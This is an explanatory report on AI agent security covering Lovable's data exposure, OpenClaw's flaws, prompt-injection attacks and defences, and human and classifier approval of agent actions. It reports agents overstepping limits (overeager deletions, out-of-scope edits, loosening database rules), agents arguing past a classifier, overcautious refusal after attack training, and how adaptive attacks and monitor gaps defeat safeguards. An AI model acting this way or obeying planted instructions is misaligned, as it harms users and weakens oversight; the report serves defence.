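Lovable released a fix within two hours of the public report and began making existing public projects private. It had not said how many people were affected, and was still checking whose projects other users had opened. It says private projects were never exposed. But some of the public source code contained database passwords, so a flaw in the platform could also expose an app's database. The Next Web reports that one such database belonged to a Danish non-profit and held names, job titles and customer numbers for payments.

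### Why customers cannot act as a check

The owner of the clinic's booking app would probably test it by signing in and making an appointment, which would work with or without row-level security. To find the flaw, the owner would have to know that users might be able to open each other's records, and then try it or read the database rules. Similarly, the reporter using Orchids had little chance of spotting one hostile line in code that nobody expected a person to read.

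Customers who ask for a secure app seem to get one with fewer flaws. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had one coding agent build six web apps twice, once from an ordinary prompt and once from the same prompt plus a list of security requirements. The ordinary versions had 51 confirmed flaws and the security-aware versions had 24, none of them rated high or critical. Each version came from a single attempt, so chance may account for some of the difference. The improvement also depended on someone writing the requirements. Only manual testing found the most severe flaw, so a customer who relied on an automated scanner would have missed it.

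In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul (2026) argues that agents often recommend insecure settings because those are the easiest way to get an app working. If the clinic's page won't load its appointments, an agent can solve the problem by letting everyone read the table, which looks like a successful repair to the owner.

Settings written in plain language can also mislead people. Lovable's free plan used to make every project public, which let others see the source code and the customer's conversations with the AI as well as the finished app. Many non-technical customers thought "public" meant only that others could visit the app.

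Professional programmers make these mistakes as well. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who has tested OpenClaw, told 404 Media that even experienced developers overlook security (*Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*). But a programmer can usually understand a warning about a missing database rule and write the rule, while someone who has never seen the code may have to ask the same agent to fix it and has no good way to check the result.

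This weakens Lovable's argument about responsibility. Its terms can make customers legally responsible for a database they may be unable to inspect. The platform creates the database rules and can test them before it publishes an app, so it is better placed to check them. Koul recommends tools and templates that are secure by default. Lovable has since brought in Aikido to offer automated security testing, which should catch some faults, though Andročec's result suggests it will not catch them all.

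### OpenClaw's access and its early flaws

OpenClaw is a personal agent that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released in November 2025. It was originally called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot. Owners send it requests through a chat app such as Telegram or Signal. Its harness, a program called the gateway, runs on the owner's computer or a rented server. OpenClaw can run any shell command, read and change files, and send messages. Many owners also connect it to their email and calendar.

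The owner manages the gateway through a control panel in a web browser. By default, only the machine running the gateway can reach this panel, but some owners put it on the public internet to use it from elsewhere. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required a token before a visitor could do anything.

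Techzine reports that another company, SecurityScorecard, found control panels at 28,663 internet addresses and judged 12,812 of them open to a complete takeover. The total had passed 135,000 by 12 February, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). These are counts of systems that attackers could find or might be able to enter, not of actual break-ins.

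O'Reilly demonstrated that a stranger could get in through a badly configured gateway and reach whatever the owner had connected, including Signal messages. One flaw he found was misplaced trust in proxies, which are programs that relay connections. If a gateway treats connections from its own machine as the owner's, a stranger whose connection is relayed through a proxy on that machine can be treated as the owner.

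In late January, the security company DepthFirst discovered another flaw in OpenClaw. A malicious link or website could make the control panel send its token to an attacker, who could then loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and notes that it affected even gateways reachable only from the owner's machine, because the owner's browser made the connection. The counts of exposed panels therefore leave out many people who were at risk. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the first press report on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

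O'Reilly points out that all the flaws he found were types that have affected ordinary software for decades. But a stolen OpenClaw token could give an attacker access to the owner's files, messages and command line, whereas a stolen login token for many websites gives access to only one account on that site.

### What OpenClaw has fixed and what it leaves to the owner

O'Reilly says Steinberger took his reports seriously and quickly began releasing fixes. By May 2026 the gateway refused connections unless the owner had set up a way to authenticate them, according to OpenClaw's documentation. It also handled relayed connections more strictly. A stranger who messaged the agent normally received a pairing code, and the agent ignored the message until the owner approved the sender.

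In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw that found 24 further vulnerabilities, two of them high in severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action. In some cases the software had checked permission for one action and then performed another. The number of flaws is not surprising for a large, young program. OpenClaw's *Security* now calls the software's defaults conservative but lists exceptions. For example, the version packaged for containers, which are isolated software environments, accepts network connections by default.

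The remaining disagreement is over choices OpenClaw made deliberately. In May, its agent ran commands on the owner's machine without asking, and its sandbox was off by default. OpenClaw called the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". It also said it usually closes prompt injection reports unless the attacker gets past a login, sandbox or other boundary.

This rule is reasonable for sorting bug reports, because OpenClaw assumes a single trusted owner and its developers cannot fix the language model's susceptibility to planted text. But if the agent runs commands without approval or a sandbox, an instruction hidden in an email may take effect without crossing any boundary. The rule then excludes one of the most likely ways an owner could be harmed. OpenClaw does warn that prompt injection can happen even if only the owner can message the agent.

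Microsoft (2026) concluded in February that OpenClaw should not run on an ordinary personal or work computer. It advises anyone trying OpenClaw to use a separate machine or virtual machine, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data, and to expect to rebuild the system regularly. The agent reads untrusted text and can install skills written by strangers, and some of those skills have contained malware. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, tells users to add their own safeguards because the built-in ones are limited.

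Many owners are unlikely to do so. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, was easier to install and added a sandbox for untrusted code, but it left the sandbox off by default and stored secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Easier installation probably brings in more people who don't know which settings to change.

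Following Microsoft's advice also makes a personal agent much less useful, because an assistant with no access to its owner's accounts cannot sort their email or manage their calendar. The owner can still keep it away from company servers and the password manager, but an agent that sorts email has to read messages from strangers.

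## Training and filtering models to resist injection

Developers can train an agent's model not to follow instructions in untrusted text, or screen that text before it reaches the model. Both defences have improved considerably since 2025, but neither guarantees protection.

### Training the model

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is a method for training a model to prioritize instructions by source. The developer's system prompt outranks the user's request, which outranks anything a tool returns. During training, the model receives conflicting instructions from different sources and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. The trained model still takes in the same labelled context and outputs text and tool calls, but a command in a web page is less likely to affect that output.

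The remaining risk can be large. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained this way. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, prewritten attacks succeeded in 47% of runs on average. Ye and colleagues found that models mistake planted text for a user's words. This may explain such failures, because ranking instructions by source can't help a model that misidentifies the source.

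Developers can train a model on attacks by planting instructions in documents and teaching the model to continue with the user's task. A defence called StruQ trains the model to imitate correct responses, while Meta-SecAlign trains it to prefer a correct response over one that follows the planted instructions. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward only if it finishes the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted.

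A model trained on attacks may still fail against a kind it has never seen, and it may also become too cautious to be useful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when not under attack, but only 15% after He and colleagues trained it to imitate correct responses to one collection of attacks. They suggest that such training can teach a model to refuse or stop whenever it reads something phrased as a command. That would seriously hamper a coding agent that needs to follow the instructions in a README.

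### Filters, added rules and probes

Only someone with access to a model's weights can retrain it, which rules out most companies that use Claude or GPT. They can add a filter instead. This is usually a small classifier that scores a piece of text or labels it safe or unsafe, and the software around the model discards whatever the filter flags. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter protects only the channels it is installed on. If it checks only the user's requests, it will miss an instruction in a file that the agent opens later.

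Filters also miss attacks that look like ordinary text, and they can discard useful material along with an attack. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, with the small open model Qwen3-4B. It stopped every attack of two blunt kinds, but 31% of attacks of a more tailored kind succeeded. Against another kind, it cut the success rate from 46% to 0.24%, but the agent then finished the user's task in only 16% of runs, compared with 32% without a filter. Task completion fell because PromptGuard discards the whole document when it finds something suspicious, so an agent asked to fix a crash could lose the crash report.

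A company can also add rules to the model's prompt. Spotlighting, which Microsoft used in its Azure DevOps server, marks untrusted text, and "sandwiching" repeats the user's request after that text. Wu and colleagues wrote longer security rules for coding agents, based on known attacks. Across six models, these rules reduced the share of harmful requests that agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. With Llama Guard 3, a filter that runs as a separate eight-billion-parameter model, the share was 42.7%. The test measured obedience to harmful requests in general and did not isolate planted instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about injection. Added rules also work only if the model follows them over the other text in its context.

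A probe is a classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text and outputs a score, such as the probability that an attack is under way. OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to its safeguards for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, a different problem from injection. In principle, a probe could catch an attack whose wording would fool a filter. But it also learns from examples, so it may miss new attacks. And if the model misidentifies who is speaking, the probe can make the same mistake, as Ye and colleagues' classifier did.

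### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The usual measure of these defences is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It has to be read alongside the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of zero.

A low rate can still leave an attacker with good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

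1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's published report on its safety tests of a new model.) When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%. Independent attempts would have reached that level by about the eighth, so some of the test scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better with every attempt.

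Success rates also depend on the setting. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was doing, how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from them.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Until late 2025, researchers mostly tested a new defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general-purpose attack program with a small budget. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these tests were misleading. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

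The team used adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the particular defence. They built three programs, each with a different search method, that try text on the defended model, score the result and use the scores to write better candidates. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the results below are for several aimed at injection.

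| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter incoming text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 71% |
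| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, attack success rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and sandwiching, and Meta-SecAlign reported 2%. Each defence was tested in roughly the way its inventors had chosen, so the table does not show which one is best.

On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every one. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against a determined person.

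These conditions were demanding because the team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and let the program attacking the filters see each filter's confidence score. Someone who files a malicious bug report with a company normally can't see how the company's filter scored the text or whether the agent obeyed it. But many filters are free to download, and anyone can subscribe to Claude Code or Codex, so an attacker can practise in private and plant only the version that works.

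Nasr and colleagues describe filters as "useful—but limited" defences that are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The main lesson is that testing can show that a defence is broken, but failed attacks show only that those attackers did not find a way through.

Automated attacks have since become stronger. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attack program against a version of Meta-SecAlign and tested it on 13 benchmarks. The program succeeded on the first attempt 87% of the time and always succeeded within ten attempts. When its training covered a wider range of tasks, the first-attempt rate rose to 99%.

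### PIPETTE and the value of varied attacks

Model developers use similar programs for defence. They attack their own model and train it on every attack that works. A program that finds more attacks might make this training more effective.

He and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two existing attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each program attacked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained both models on each program's attacks in two ways, by imitating correct responses and by reinforcement learning, which gave four setups. Finally, they attacked the trained models with one prewritten attack and two programs that kept rewriting their attacks, none of which was used in training. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates. Its last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack program.

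| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more working attacks than RL-Hammer on both models (7,132 vs. 4,282 on Qwen3-4B and 1,783 vs. 1,671 on Llama-3.1-8B), but the defence built from PISmith's attacks was the weaker one in three of the four setups.

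That result is less certain than it sounds because the final test had only 40 tasks, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. The biggest difference is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, but the other three are only one or two tasks each. The two Llama collections were also almost the same size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical work. The experiment shows that a larger collection can fail to help, but not that larger collections are generally worse, since PIPETTE's collection was both the largest and the most effective.

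The researchers' explanation is that once an attack program finds a trick that works, it can collect easy rewards by rewording the trick for one task after another. Both older programs encourage variety but measure it by wording. The RL-Hammer paper reported that its program could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE measures variety by technique instead. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and a statistical method condenses these descriptions into a list of basic techniques. Another language model then rates how fully the list explains each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack program earns an extra reward of

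*S* × (1 − *E*),

where *S* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and *E* is the rating. A working attack that the list explains completely earns nothing extra, while one that uses an entirely new technique earns the full point. PIPETTE rebuilds the list regularly, so a new technique soon stops earning the bonus.

To test this explanation, the researchers measured how well each collection's techniques accounted for a type of attack that none of the programs had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at a rating of about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the idea that variety matters, but nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. The researchers also say they have not established that repetition is the only cause.

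The other half of PIPETTE changes how the model trains on the attacks. Before acting, the model learns to check whether the latest tool output contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole task, so an agent that ignores an attack but abandons the user's work scores the same as an agent that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE adds a score for each token, based on the logarithm of

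P(token | told to ignore the attack) ÷ P(token | told to obey it).

A token gets a positive score if it is more likely when the model is told to ignore the attack. Training can then discourage the steps that served the attacker without discouraging those that served the user.

After PIPETTE training, prewritten attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against each of the two small models, compared with 33% against the original Qwen3-4B and 13% against the original Llama-3.1-8B. The training didn't make the models less useful for ordinary tasks, either. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of them, up from 62% before the training.

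The researchers also tried persistent attackers, which could make about 250 attempts at each of the 40 tasks and learn from the results. The more successful of the two attack programs achieved these rates:

| Model | Original model | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
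| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Instruction hierarchy already built in | 10.0% |

There was some cost on Qwen3.6-27B, which finished the user's task in 90% of these attacked runs with PIPETTE and 97.5% without it.

These reductions are impressive, but Meta-SecAlign's 12.5% is a reason for caution, because Nasr et al. had broken the same defence 96% of the time, also on AgentDojo. The attackers differed, and the tasks and models may have too. He et al. used a small, four-billion-parameter model to write the attacks and gave it standard instructions that were not tailored to PIPETTE. The attack success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked, and PIPETTE has not yet been tested in that way. The AgentDojo tasks also did not involve writing software.

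Another weakness is that PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the original model. Training may create new flaws that only an attack on the hardened model would reveal. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training on attacks produced meaningful robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks during training. The PIPETTE paper leaves repeated rounds of attack and training for future work.

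### What the companies report about their models

The largest developers now publish injection results for their own models, and these show marked improvement. *Prompt Injection Robustness* compares Claude Opus 4.6 with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In computer use with extended thinking, the success rate of a single injection attempt fell from 17.8% to 0.43%. In browser use without safeguards, it fell from 80.41% to 0.68%, or one case in 148. Safeguards had already reduced the older model's browser rate to 7.43%, so protections outside the model can help substantially even when imperfect.

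For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is very resistant. If it is the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

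Newer models are not always more resistant. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in tests of coding and computer use, so the older Mythos Preview seems to have done better. But Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic has since upgraded the model twice, most recently in November. The June figures therefore don't describe the current model or the attacks it now faces.

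OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for coding agents, and it means that 2.87% of those attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6, which failed rarely against direct attacks and more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

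*FrontierBreach*, a recent benchmark of long business tasks from the outside company PromptArmor, claims to be the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in a benchmark that breaks every model. If the claim is right, the model withstood every other known test, which reflects well on Google, but those tests would also have wrongly suggested that it was safe.

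The difference between 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 0.41% for Fable 5 does not show that Claude is seven times safer, because the companies chose their own attacks and tasks, and only some results include safeguards around the model. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on every model with the same software around it. Based on a study of 14 models, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method along these lines that uses adaptive attacks and changes one variable at a time.

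The better evidence of progress comes from comparing successive models from one company on the same test. A fall from 17.8% to 0.43% is too large to dismiss, even if developers have partly learned to defend against the kinds of attack they test. It means many attacks that would have worked in early 2026 now fail.

However, no test of this kind can show that the success rate of attacks is zero. In the test Anthropic commissioned in July, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode, but the true rate for attacks of that kind could still have been as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher for attacks that nobody tried.

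If 10,000 agents read the same malicious instruction in a popular package, the attacker would control about 209 of them at a 2.09% attack success rate and about 41 at 0.41%. The lower rate is a fivefold improvement, but each of those 41 agents would still have every permission its owner had granted.

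## Approval of actions by a person or a second model

The harness carries out the model's tool calls, so it can hold a call until someone has checked it. This check can stop a harmful call whether the model followed a planted instruction or made a mistake. Users used to do the checking, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting a second model do it instead.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

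In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. It shows the user the proposed action and asks whether to go ahead. This protects users who read the request, understand what the action will do and can tell whether it belongs to the task.

An approval prompt may not give the user enough information to judge whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports. Some users turn the prompts off because a single session can produce hundreds of them.

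People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which is known as approval fatigue when it happens to users of coding agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired. An option such as "don't ask again" treats one approval as a lasting permission, even if the user gave it out of fatigue.

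Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was nearly as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how carefully they approve actions. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

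According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not tire, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests more strongly that they check permission prompts less carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

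Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice permits almost any action. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

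### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Claude Code's approval classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89% of them (937).

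In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught the command in 137 cases and both missed it in 110. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so most missed the command even when fresh. Some may not have understood it. They also had less reason to worry than developers on their own machines, because nothing of their own was at risk in someone else's test environment. Such developers could well catch more, though they would have to catch far more to match the classifier.

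People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging by the study's counts, people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of these, slightly more than an automated reviewer did. The prompts described each action in plain language, and 18 prompts are unlikely to tire anyone. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants a reason to stay alert, whereas a developer may click through hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one appears.

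A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule in advance for each category of action, such as deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved many of the harmful actions when prompted. Letting users write their own rules does not help much if they mostly choose "ask".

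### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and current versions start interactive terminal sessions in it on every plan. Anthropic describes the order in which the harness now handles a tool call, which has a few exceptions:

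1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which is slower and takes more compute, runs only occasionally.

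Both stages judge whether the user authorised the action as well as whether it is dangerous. The classifier blocks many actions by default, including mass deletions, sending private data to outsiders and disabling security checks. A user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the specific action. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, because the agent would be choosing which branches to delete.

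The current rules also block the agent from deleting stored data that it did not create and the user did not name, so the classifier would probably have stopped a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

### Why the classifier does not read tool results

A separate probe scans tool results, including files, web pages and shell command output, before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to the context. The agent still receives the suspicious text, which a filter such as PromptGuard would discard.

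The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out tool results because they can contain text planted by an attacker, which might hijack the classifier along with the agent. If a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a website, the classifier never reads the file, but it can detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user did not mention. The protection is incomplete because outsiders can sometimes write to a project's instruction file.

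Anthropic also leaves the agent's own explanations out of the classifier's input. While working to finish a task, an agent might generate an argument that the user had already approved a deletion, and the classifier might allow the deletion as a result. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

Leaving out tool results can prevent the classifier from recognizing unauthorized actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4312, the classifier can't tell whose job that is, because the answer is in the output of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with a checker that they could run on several models. When the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the checker missed 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Tool results did not help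 overall when the request didn't state the limits. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague helps a checker only if it also knows the user meant their own jobs.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block, so a mistaken block usually means one extra attempt. The user can also look up blocked actions and approve one for a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. When nobody is present to answer prompts, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

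The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". This would have helped Lemkin, whose eleven warnings went only to the agent. But the classifier rereads the conversation for these limits each time, so a limit can be lost when the harness shortens the context. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

### How often auto mode is wrong

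A classifier can fail by allowing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic published both error rates in March:

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

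The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most relevant of these figures to everyday mistakes because it comes from actions agents really attempted. It is imprecise because it represents only about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent proposed to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

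Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked and withheld another set. Anthropic responded mainly by giving auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. When retested on the withheld attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

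The improvement on unseen attacks is the stronger result, since Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks it was given. Anthropic reported these rates. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the exercise a pilot and focuses on unresolved design questions. One question is whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early interrupts harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

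Independent tests with vague requests produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 operations tasks that did not say exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. One reason is that auto mode's classifier does not review edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When an expected command was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

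Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Their checkers approved many out-of-scope actions:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

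With the original requests, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any checker could distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. Stronger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

The 17% and 81% figures could both be right. Anthropic used actions from real sessions, while both outside teams used a benchmark designed to be ambiguous. The limits the agents broke were also mostly unstated, so a person who saw only the same request might have approved the same actions. But the user who wrote the request would often know which jobs or files they meant.

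### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, and in manual mode it asks the user when it needs to do something outside, such as contact a website. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives Codex no extra permissions. The two systems differ in what they check and what the reviewer can read:

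| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some uses of outside tools and websites |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the project's instruction file and most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
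| Response to repeated blocks | Manual prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops its current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Because OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results, it can find out who owns a job before Codex cancels it. It can also look up missing information itself. But it may read the same planted text that misled the main agent.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the others and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and a person had to step in for the other three.

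In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of those extra cases because they were not serious, and that its researchers often agreed.

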